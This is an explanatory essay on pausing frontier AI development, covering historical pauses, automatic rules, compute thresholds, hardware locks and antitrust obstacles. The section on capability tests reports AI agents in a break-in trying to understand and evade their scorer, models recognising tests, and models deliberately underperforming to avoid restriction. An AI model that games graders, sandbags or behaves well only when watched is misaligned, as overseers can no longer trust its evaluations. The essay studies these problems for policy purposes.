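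Both government pauses were to last until officials finished writing a document, so slow drafting prolonged them. The 2014 pause formally continued at every department that never wrote its own review policy, long after NIH had resumed funding. Under OpenAI's rule for Critical models, by contrast, the company can end a halt too soon by drafting its own safeguards quickly. A fixed end date would prevent endless delay, but the pause could expire before anyone had learned enough.

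Pausing research makes sense if it gives people time to answer the question that prompted the pause. In AI, a pause can allow time to answer some narrow questions that engineers can test, such as whether OpenAI had closed the gap behind its September pause. It is much less clear that a year's pause would reveal whether a model far more capable than today's would remain under human control, unless researchers used the year to develop better ways of finding out. AI also keeps changing, and if a pause binds only some developers, the others may have built something new before the question is answered.

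The government also paused virus research by withholding its own money, so privately funded laboratories could continue. Frontier AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a similar funding pause would barely affect them.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Scientists themselves started the pause that AI researchers most often cite as a model. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. NIH turned these into formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the experiments proved less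 dangerous than feared.

The scientists at Asilomar agreed on how to contain the experiments without having to agree on exactly how dangerous they were. They chose more secure laboratories for riskier work and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Because these precautions were available within months, the pause could be short. In 2014, flu researchers already had secure laboratories, and their critics mainly feared that people would make mistakes inside them.

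Berg's request also went to a small community in which most people worked at universities, relied on public grants and published their results. A laboratory that ignored the request would have found it hard to publish the work and could have lost its funding. Laboratories that waited risked losing credit for a discovery, but not customers or investors. There are also few leading AI developers, but each can profit from research it never publishes, and a rival might not notice a breach until the product came out.

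A joint AI pause would have the best chance of succeeding if the developers chose a problem to solve that was as concrete as keeping bacteria inside a laboratory. One candidate is preventing AI agents from escaping a test environment, since outsiders could test the proposed safeguards by attacking them.

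## How do automatic rules fail?

The pauses in virus and DNA research began because particular people decided it was time to stop. An automatic rule takes effect as soon as it is triggered, so nobody has to make that decision. This is useful because people can fail to act even when stopping is easy. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The managers of an AI company with a rival close behind have much stronger reasons not to pause.

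Automatic rules still fail, mostly because of how people respond to them. Investors who expect a trading halt sell before it starts, and politicians who cannot meet a target change it. AI rules rely mainly on two triggers, training compute and capability test results, and both are less reliable than they look.

### A trading halt that made people sell

After sharp price swings in 2015, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when share prices move too far. From 1 January 2016, a 5 percent rise or fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

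On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5 percent and trading stopped. When trading resumed, the index's loss reached 7 percent within seven minutes. On 7 January the index hit both limits again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that night. In a statement carried by China Daily (2016), a spokesman said the rule's negative effects outweighed its positive ones.

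In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to explain why a trading halt can hasten the price fall it is meant to stop (the mechanism appears in an earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). In the model, the more optimistic investors borrow to buy extra shares. They can sell if bad news arrives while the market is open, but once it closes they are stuck with both the shares and the debt. So they sell before the halt until they owe nothing, and the price has to fall far enough for the pessimists to buy.

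Suppose optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and think a share is worth 100, while pessimists own the rest and think it is worth 90. The price is about 99 in normal trading but must fall to 90 when the market closes. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the price would start near 95 and fall by only about 5. The drop is therefore larger when pessimists own less of the wealth. Investors can foresee this drop, so they start selling before the index reaches the limit that triggers the closure, which makes the index more likely to reach it. Traders call this the magnet effect.

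Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a test of the model on American share futures from 2013 to 2020. Prices became increasingly volatile as the market approached the limit. This fits the model, but markets are usually more volatile in a steep fall anyway.

Other evidence favours circuit breakers. In March 2020, they halted American trading four times. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market. The first two American limits were also further apart, at 7 and 13 percent, so investors returning from the first halt were not within two points of being locked in for the day.

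China's limits were too tight for such a volatile market. They would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016). By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, that count is probably too low, because it uses prices from when nobody was selling to get ahead of a halt. The circuit breaker probably worsened a fall that would have happened anyway. A ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and the regulator denied that its rule was the main reason for the slump, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*.

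An AI rule could have the same flaw if one event stopped every developer. Suppose a law halted all large training runs in the country once any developer's model failed a safety test. A developer that heard a rival was close to failing would have reason to start its biggest run immediately and release whatever it had ready, so developers would rush most in the months before the halt. This is a prediction, since no such law has existed. A law with a distant start date creates a milder version of the problem, because companies can rush to finish projects before it applies.

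A waiting period for every new model mostly avoids giving developers a new reason to hurry, because a developer that hurries still has to wait the full 14 or 60 days.

### A repair that had to wait seven days

Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on a blockchain. Users who deposit or borrow cryptocurrency earn a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the programs. In 2021, any change took seven days, including a review period, the vote and a compulsory wait after approval. Tally, a newsletter about this kind of governance, explains that the delay let users protect themselves against malicious changes or leave if they disagreed with a change.

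In September 2021 the token holders approved Proposal 62 by 729,781 votes to none. The proposal changed how the service distributed COMP, but it contained a bug that let some users claim far too much. Compound (2021) and press reports give the following timeline.

| Date in 2021 | What happened | Tokens involved |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Proposal 62 took effect | About 280,000 exposed to the bug |
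| Within hours | A member submitted Proposal 63, to switch off rewards for the time being | |
| 3 October | Someone released a backlog of tokens into the faulty program | About 202,000 more exposed |
| 6 October | The member withdrew Proposal 63 after the vote | |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 fixed the bug | About 130,000 still unclaimed |

By the first night, users had claimed about 168,000 tokens, worth about $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Even a one-day procedure would have been too slow to prevent those claims.

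The delay is more clearly to blame for what happened on 3 October. Most of the tokens reserved for users sat in a separate program that released them only when someone triggered it, and nobody had for about two months. CoinGape's *COMP tanks 8% after facing second exploit in less than a week* quotes a statement from Compound's founder saying that developers had hoped to get a fix in place before that happened. They were still waiting when someone released the backlog, worth $68 million. Four users soon took $21.5 million, according to Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again*.

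By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 tokens, but roughly 200,000, worth around $60 million, were still missing.

Nobody had caught the bug during the earlier delay either, although several members had checked Proposal 62 and it had gone through the same review and vote as any other change. The repair was held up further when the member behind Proposal 63 withdrew it because it would have broken other companies' services, which collected the rewards automatically.

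An AI law could create the same problem if it treated a repaired model as a new one. Once Anthropic had fixed the bypass in Fable, it needed only the government's agreement to put the model back into service. If every modified model had needed a fixed 60-day review, users would have had to keep the flawed version or go without for two months. Legislators could delay only the changes that loosen safeguards and let repairs through at once, but someone would have to decide which kind each change is. That can be hard to tell. Proposal 62, for example, was partly a set of bug fixes.

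### A target that moved

In December 1985 the US Congress tried to force itself to balance the budget. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than $10 billion, the president had to cut spending across the board, with half the cuts coming from defence, though many programmes were exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) quotes Senator Phil Gramm's later explanation that the law's sponsors wanted the threat of cuts to "force compromise and action" and never aimed to trigger them.

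| Fiscal year | Original limit ($ billion) | Limit after 1987 ($ billion) | Automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | | $11.7 billion, carried out |
| 1987 | 144 | | None |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | $20 billion, replaced by a budget deal |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | None |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | $16.1 billion, reduced to $4.55 billion |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | $83.4 billion due, replaced by a new law |
| 1992 | | 28 | |
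| 1993 | | 0 | |

The government could meet the limit on paper more easily than it could reduce the deficit. Officials measured the deficit from a forecast made each August, so the government could move a payment outside the period they counted, or include one-time proceeds from selling an asset. The forecasts were also open to dispute. President Reagan claimed that his 1987 budget met the limit, but Congress's analysts found it $15.7 billion over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Budget $15 Billion Too High, Analysts Claim*. They thought the White House had underestimated military spending by $14 billion.

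Keith (2004) calculates in *Budget Sequesters* that in the three years with automatic cuts, the actual deficit exceeded the limit by an average of about $60 billion. In 1987, Congress also postponed the deadline for balancing the budget by two years and raised the interim deficit limits.

By October 1990, the forecast deficit for 1991 was $147.3 billion, against a limit of $64 billion. The law required cuts of 34.7 percent to defence programmes and 31.6 percent to others. Congress and President Bush instead agreed on a five-year, $500 billion package of deficit reductions, and in effect abandoned the targets. In one sense the law had worked, because the threat of cuts produced the compromise that Gramm wanted. But this took five years, and by then the required cuts were so large that Congress had to replace the rule to escape them.

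The 1990 law mainly controlled what Congress itself did. It capped annual spending and required Congress to offset the cost of tax cuts and new benefits. Earlier promises about the deficit had been harder to keep, because the deficit also grows when the economy slows. No large automatic cuts took effect under the new system, although Congress later passed special laws to avoid some.

The 1985 formula also needed officials to apply it. Two budget offices, one working for the president and the other for Congress, estimated the deficit. The Comptroller General, who headed Congress's audit office, reviewed their figures and told the president what to cut. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by a vote of seven to two. According to the majority opinion, Congress would in effect control how the law was carried out because it could remove the Comptroller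 General.

The Court rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the job was essentially mechanical. It said the Comptroller General had to interpret the law and "exercise judgment concerning facts that affect the application of the Act". In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office. The House had originally wanted the Comptroller General involved because it thought the budget office favoured the president. The supposedly automatic rule now depended on a forecast by one of the parties it was meant to bind.

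The SAFE AI Act would allow a legal limit on the pace of AI progress, but that limit would also depend on someone's estimates. Officials would have to choose the benchmarks and estimate how far the next model would exceed the last one. If the developer supplied the estimate, it would be in the same position as the White House in 1986. A developer could also exploit a single test date, as the government exploited the August forecast, by testing a model and then training it further or giving it better tools.

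Congress's experience suggests that it is better to bind a company to things it controls. Outsiders can check much more easily whether a company keeps model-written code away from the internet than whether it has kept the risk of catastrophe below a promised level.

### One formula for 400,000 people

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared its benefit records with annual incomes reported to the tax office, to find people it had overpaid. When it lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that much every fortnight. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

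To see the error, suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full $500 each time. She then works for the other 13 fortnights of the year, earning $2,000 in each, and claims nothing. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Earnings | Correct benefit |
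|---|---|---|
| What happened | $0 | $500 |
| What averaging assumes | $1,000 | $50 |

The formula produces an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, so the government bills her for $5,850 that she doesn't owe. Averaging is accurate only for people with a steady income, and many people claim benefits because their income has stopped for part of the year.

Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it ended in November 2019, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts based on averaging. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also found that the scheme's method gave inaccurate results and broke the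 income rules in Australia's social security law, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

The software was only partly to blame. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the report described a scheme that people knew from the start was inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also examined the people and bodies that might have stopped it, including government lawyers, an appeals tribunal and the ombudsman, and found that they did not or could not. The formula had removed the official who would once have looked at each case, and no one more senior made up for the loss of that check.

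AI companies already apply automatic rules to their users on a much larger scale. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Each day it flags 950 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones. If a weaker model simply answers the flagged requests, as with Fable, a mistake does the user little harm. But if the company closed the account and left the user to prove their innocence, it would repeat Robodebt, since about 999 in every 1,000 flagged requests would be harmless.

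It can be reasonable to put the burden of proof on a developer. Under OpenAI's rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can quickly show that an urgent alert is false. This is much like Robodebt's presumption of guilt, but a mistaken pause wastes some of the company's computing time, while a Robodebt letter could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

### Why computation thresholds age

Averaging appealed to the Australian government because the tax office already had the annual figure. Training computation appeals to legislators for a similar reason, since a developer can calculate it in advance. A common rule of thumb is to allow six operations for each weight in the model and each token (a word or fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs

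6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The threshold stays the same, but over time better data and designs let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halves every h months, an ability that takes C operations today will take C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. The table applies this formula to a model that just reaches California's threshold of 10^26 operations today.

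| Computation needed halves every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 12 months | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 24 months | 7.1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

Published estimates for language models are uncertain but mostly closer to the first two rows than to the third. In the first row, a developer could match today's model after three years with less than half of the EU's computation threshold and less than a twentieth of California's.

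Some of the improvement also comes from computation that a training threshold does not count. Since late 2024, developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming by letting them reason at length before answering, which takes computation each time someone uses the model. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on several tests of these skills. The model R1 was built on took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the EU's threshold, according to DeepSeek's own figures and the rule of thumb above. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on much of the large model's skill with little computation.

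A fixed compute threshold becomes too strict as chips get cheaper, because more companies will cross it with models that are well behind the frontier. A law can then cover many fairly harmless models while missing a dangerous one that someone trained efficiently or deliberately kept below the threshold.

Lawmakers can revise a computation threshold. The European Commission can change its own, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. But each revision requires the kind of judgment that a fixed number was supposed to replace, and exposes the decision to lobbying again. Training computation is still a good way to decide which developers should have to test their models and report the results, but it is too crude a measure for deciding which models are dangerous enough to stop.

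### What a test score can hide

Capability tests give noisy results. Suppose a rule applies to any model that completes at least half of 100 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55 percent. The model will still score below 50 about 13 percent of the time by chance. If the developer runs the test five times with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one score below 50 rises to about half. A developer trying to avoid the rule could report only that score and argue that the other runs were flawed. Fixing the number of runs in advance would prevent this, and using more tasks would reduce the noise, though realistic tests of hacking or laboratory work are slow and expensive to build.

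A test also shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Someone with better tools or more patience may get more, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. Anthropic's early lapses in testing and OpenAI's experience with the Hugging Face break-in suggest that a company can underestimate a model without being dishonest.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some support to the worry that evaluators will go easy on developers who pay them. The auditors reported much more honestly when a central fund paid them and they could not choose which factories they inspected. An AI law could copy both features, but there are so few qualified evaluators that many will have worked for a developer or hope to.

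The newest problem is that the model may recognise the test. Studies in 2025 found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from ordinary use much better than chance. When researchers weakened the internal signals that seemed to represent this recognition, some models behaved worse. Astra's perfect record in the tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident could mean that it is a safer model, or only that it recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason.

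Models have also tried to find out how testers would grade them. Perez quotes an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that the agents "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by stealing the answers. They also tried to evade the scorer. A score from such a test may reflect the agents' ability to manipulate the grading more than the skill the test was supposed to measure.

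A rule that attaches consequences to a high score can lead a model to fail on purpose. In some 2025 experiments, researchers let models find out that developers would restrict or withhold them if they scored high, and a few models sometimes gave wrong answers deliberately. The researchers had designed these situations to provoke such behaviour, and usually the models did not do this. The results show that a low score does not always mean low ability, but not that models routinely hide dangerous skills.

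Testers can partly guard against a model withholding an ability by training it briefly on the task, which often brings the ability out. They can also examine its internal signals for evidence that it recognises the test. Both methods require much deeper access than developers give most outside evaluators.

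## Can a commitment be made impossible to break, or binding on rivals?

Better tests would make an AI rule easier to apply, but they would not stop the people who made the rule from repealing it. A board can amend its company's policy, a legislature can repeal its own law, and a state can leave a treaty. Lawyers can make each of these steps slower, more expensive and more public, but they cannot make them impossible.

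Hardware might come closer to making a commitment unbreakable. Researchers have proposed AI chips that would enforce a rule on their owner for a fixed term and let rivals verify that the rule was in force. The basic components exist, but nobody has demonstrated a version that rival governments could trust. Companies have also discussed slowing down together, but doing so without the government's help may be illegal in the United States.

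### What the law can hold in place

A company's own policy is the easiest commitment to undo. The company can strengthen it by making the same promise in a contract, so that someone else can sue. But the other party can release the company, as Schelling's third party could release the house buyer from the bet. American courts usually make a company that breaks a contract pay for the other side's loss, and they refuse to enforce an agreed penalty far above the likely loss. An AI company could promise to pay a charity $10 billion if the company ended a pause early, but the charity might struggle to show that it had lost anything.

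Consumer protection and securities law punish companies for misleading people. Securities law has mattered more to Anthropic since 19 November, when, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion. Investors could now sue if the company falsely told them that its 14-day rule was in force. But a company that announces a change has misled nobody, so these laws discourage secret breaches much more than announced repeals. The listing also gave Anthropic many new shareholders who might object to an expensive pause.

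A charter provision is harder to remove than a policy. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, changing a company's charter generally takes a vote of both the board and the shareholders, and the charter can require a supermajority, such as two-thirds. A company could write a waiting period into its charter and give outside trustees a veto over its removal. But people who lose money from the wait would still hold most of the votes, and members of the public who rely on it usually could not sue to enforce it.

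Legislatures have the same difficulty, because one legislature cannot normally stop the next from repealing its laws. A constitution can bind later legislatures because it is harder to change. Amending the US Constitution, for example, takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But that would make it a poor place for a computation threshold that may be out of date in two years.

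Lawmakers can postpone a date they have written into law, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Under the proposal, the duties would start once the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties but made those two dates fixed start dates.

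Changing an EU law takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and a large majority of governments, yet they agreed on this delay in about six months. The reason for it was sensible, since companies can hardly meet an unfinished standard. But companies that had prepared on time gained little over those that had waited, and others will remember that before the next deadline. The delay did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, which cover the frontier developers.

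Treaties often require a state to give notice before it withdraws. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and declared in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Notice gives other states time to respond, but the departing state can use the same time to prepare. An AI developer could gather its data and chips during a three-month notice period and start a huge training run on the day the period ended.

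### How a chip could hold its owner to a promise

A technical lock would keep a rule in force even after the owner changed its mind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI chips could provide one. A company might use such a lock to back a promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations for twelve months.

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world.
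2. The company loads the rule and its end date. Until that date the guarantee processor will not remove the rule, even on the owner's orders.
3. During training, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, stating how much computation went into them. Other processors add these figures up and block any operation that would take the model past the limit.
4. Each guarantee processor uses a secret key, which never leaves the enclosure, to sign a statement that the rule is in force until the end date. Rivals can check the signature without learning anything else about the model.
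5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a sensor triggers a mechanism that wipes the key. The mechanism can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

To avoid a gap between terms, the company can promise to renew early, for example by adding another twelve months at the end of the ninth month. The company can break this promise, but the current term stays locked if it does. Its rivals would then have three months' warning, during which its chips would still block the forbidden run.

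Two rivals would also have to decide which of them locks its chips first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the companies take turns, each locking part of its stock at a time. If company A locks a tenth of its chips and company B does not follow, A can stop there, having lost the free use of only that tenth.

Software updates are the hardest part of the design. The guarantee processor needs them because its first version will have flaws, but anyone who can install any update can install one that removes the rule. The original idea was for the chip to reject updates that broke certain permanent limits. This would require a bottom layer of software that nobody could change and that could distinguish harmful updates from repairs. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions, and that even if it were feasible, the people with the power to set the rules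 might not choose to bind themselves.

Some of the components already existed in April 2025. Several processors offered confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is working on it and lets outsiders verify facts about the chip's set-up. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, did not yet offer this for jobs that run on many chips at once, as all frontier training does, but had suggested that its next generation of chips would support it. Engineers had also built a prototype that let an outsider test a model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the test.

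No existing enclosure could withstand a determined government, and there was no reliable way to add up receipts across a huge training run. Petrie and colleagues thought that reaching a very high standard could take several years. Early versions might have to rely on locks, seals and security cameras. A year later, Barnett (2026) still wrote in *The Closing Window* that chip monitoring needed to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

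Even a perfect chip would restrict only the computation run on it. Its owner could buy or rent ordinary chips, and a country with its own factories could make them. A developer might also split a large system into several smaller models, each under the limit, and pass questions between them, although this would probably make the system less capable. A chip also cannot determine how people will use its results, since a search for security flaws looks much the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

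A limit on training computation suits this technology because a chip can count operations. But the promises that matter most, such as developing a model only if its safeguards are adequate, require judgments that nobody knows how to write as a rule for a chip.

### A pause button for computation

Some campaigners want a lock that governments could apply to every developer. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a set amount of computation anywhere in the world. It is a combination of measures at three points:

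| Point of control | Examples | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Caps on operations, licences that expire, limits on how many chips can be linked | Making a forbidden run technically impossible or very difficult |
| Tracking | A global chip register, records of each sale, identity checks on buyers | Showing who has enough chips for such a run |
| Regulation | Export controls, production quotas | Deciding who may make, buy and use chips |

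Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the three to the legs of a tripod, because the system could collapse if any one were missing. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are not ready, especially those that need new hardware, and that governments have not agreed to any of this.

The proposal depends heavily on tracking chips. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced AI chips (an invented total) and the register covers 99 percent of them. The missing 1 percent would be 100,000 chips, and Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000. If one owner managed to collect and connect the missing chips, they could be enough for a forbidden run.

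The situation today is fairly favourable because most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, and very few factories can make the best chips. Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. But smuggled chips don't appear in public records, and governments may refuse to let inspectors count the chips at military sites.

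As training becomes more efficient, computation thresholds become outdated and the missing chips become more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 a year from now at the lowest estimate and fewer than 2,000 at the highest. Any lasting pause would therefore probably also have to restrict research into more efficient training, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

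### Stopping together

A company that accepts a lock by itself may just let a rival take the lead, as in the two-company payoff table. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing to avoid this. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

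Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares the legal risks of several versions of the scheme.

| Version | What makes a developer stop | Risk under American antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses | Medium |
| Formal agreement | A promise to the other developers | High |
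| Statute | The law | Very low |

A voluntary pause is legally safe because nobody has agreed to anything, but for the same reason it provides little assurance. Commitment, notification, checks and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also be evidence in court that competitors had made an illegal agreement.

A conditional pledge is a simpler way to deal with rivals: a company promises to stop only if certain others accept the same terms. In principle the company risks very little by signing, because it can carry on as before if the others refuse. But the pledge's chance of taking effect depends heavily on how many developers must sign. Suppose seven developers each have a 90 percent chance of signing, independently of one another. If all seven must sign, the pledge has a 48 percent chance of taking effect. If five are enough, the chance rises to 97 percent, but up to two rivals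 may remain free to keep going.

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, which was a loose version of such a pledge. The offer had no agreed trigger, no agreed way to end the pause and no one to settle disputes, all of which a credible pause also needs, as Felstead points out.

Researchers could also make conditional pledges without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge whose signatories would stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months once enough researchers at every frontier company had signed. Until then, a website would keep their names secret and publish only the totals. The essay lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

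The secrecy protects researchers from punishment for a walkout that never happens, but secrecy is hard to arrange. Organisers would have to confirm where each person worked without alerting the employer, and the essay offers no safe way to do it. Foreign researchers on some American work visas would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. A signatory could also withdraw, so the pledge would depend on conscience and pressure from colleagues. A walkout would have less effect each year if AI takes over more of the research.

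### The July statement and what followed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development.

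The statement had 1,171 signatures the next day, and the blogger Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The statement imposed no duty on those who signed it, so it was not a commitment device, but it may have made one easier to create. Before July, an executive who favoured a joint slowdown could not be sure that rivals' senior staff agreed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

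The companies were more cautious. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Neither offered to stop anything in response. Meta declined to comment.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the inputs to new models, such as training computation and the use of AI to improve AI. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed him the same day. Four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued six days later.

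### The antitrust problem

According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They cite the responses of 12 September and the July statement. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

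The antitrust case against a joint pause rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors individually, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. If a court treated a joint pause as an agreement of that kind, it would probably rule the pause illegal even with proof that it had made the world safer.

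Safety arguments have also failed under the more lenient test. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damages, and state prosecutors can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against a pause that courts would uphold.

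The subscribers' evidence looks weak. Several chief executives publicly supported the same idea, but rivals can do that without an agreement, and none of them had promised the others a particular delay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint also uses Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Executives who want to coordinate openly may conclude that it is safer to say less.

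David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe are lawful because they increase output in the long run and because the law permits restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports his argument and a warning from John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies harmed their position by describing the goal as slowing down, when they could have worked on joint safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* draws the same distinction and suggests that a court would view companies more favorably if they invested together in safety research but each set its own timetable.

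That advice would reduce the legal risk but remove what makes a joint pause useful, because no company could rely on the others to wait if each set its own timetable. Embedded evaluators avoid this trade-off, since each company can invite them in without an agreement with its rivals.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration suspects is meant to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science council, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

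The suspicion is reasonable, since leading companies could use talks about pace to divide a market or delay expensive improvements. European carmakers were fined roughly $1 billion after they cooperated on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. But this risk counts more against a broad exemption than a narrow one. Congress could protect only agreements that a regulator approves in advance, that concern a named danger and that expire unless renewed, while still banning any discussion of prices or customers.

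Regulators could also help without a new law. In late 2024 they withdrew guidelines, in place since 2000, on how competitors could work together, and they have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Felstead would like new guidelines to specify when a court should weigh the benefits of a safety pause, but considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Amodei argued on 30 November that only a law could secure wide compliance.

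### Agreements between states

An American statute would not bind China, and an agreement between the two countries would need a way for each to verify the other's compliance. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the push for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". The proposal came from the companies that were ahead, so a Chinese official could fairly question their motives.

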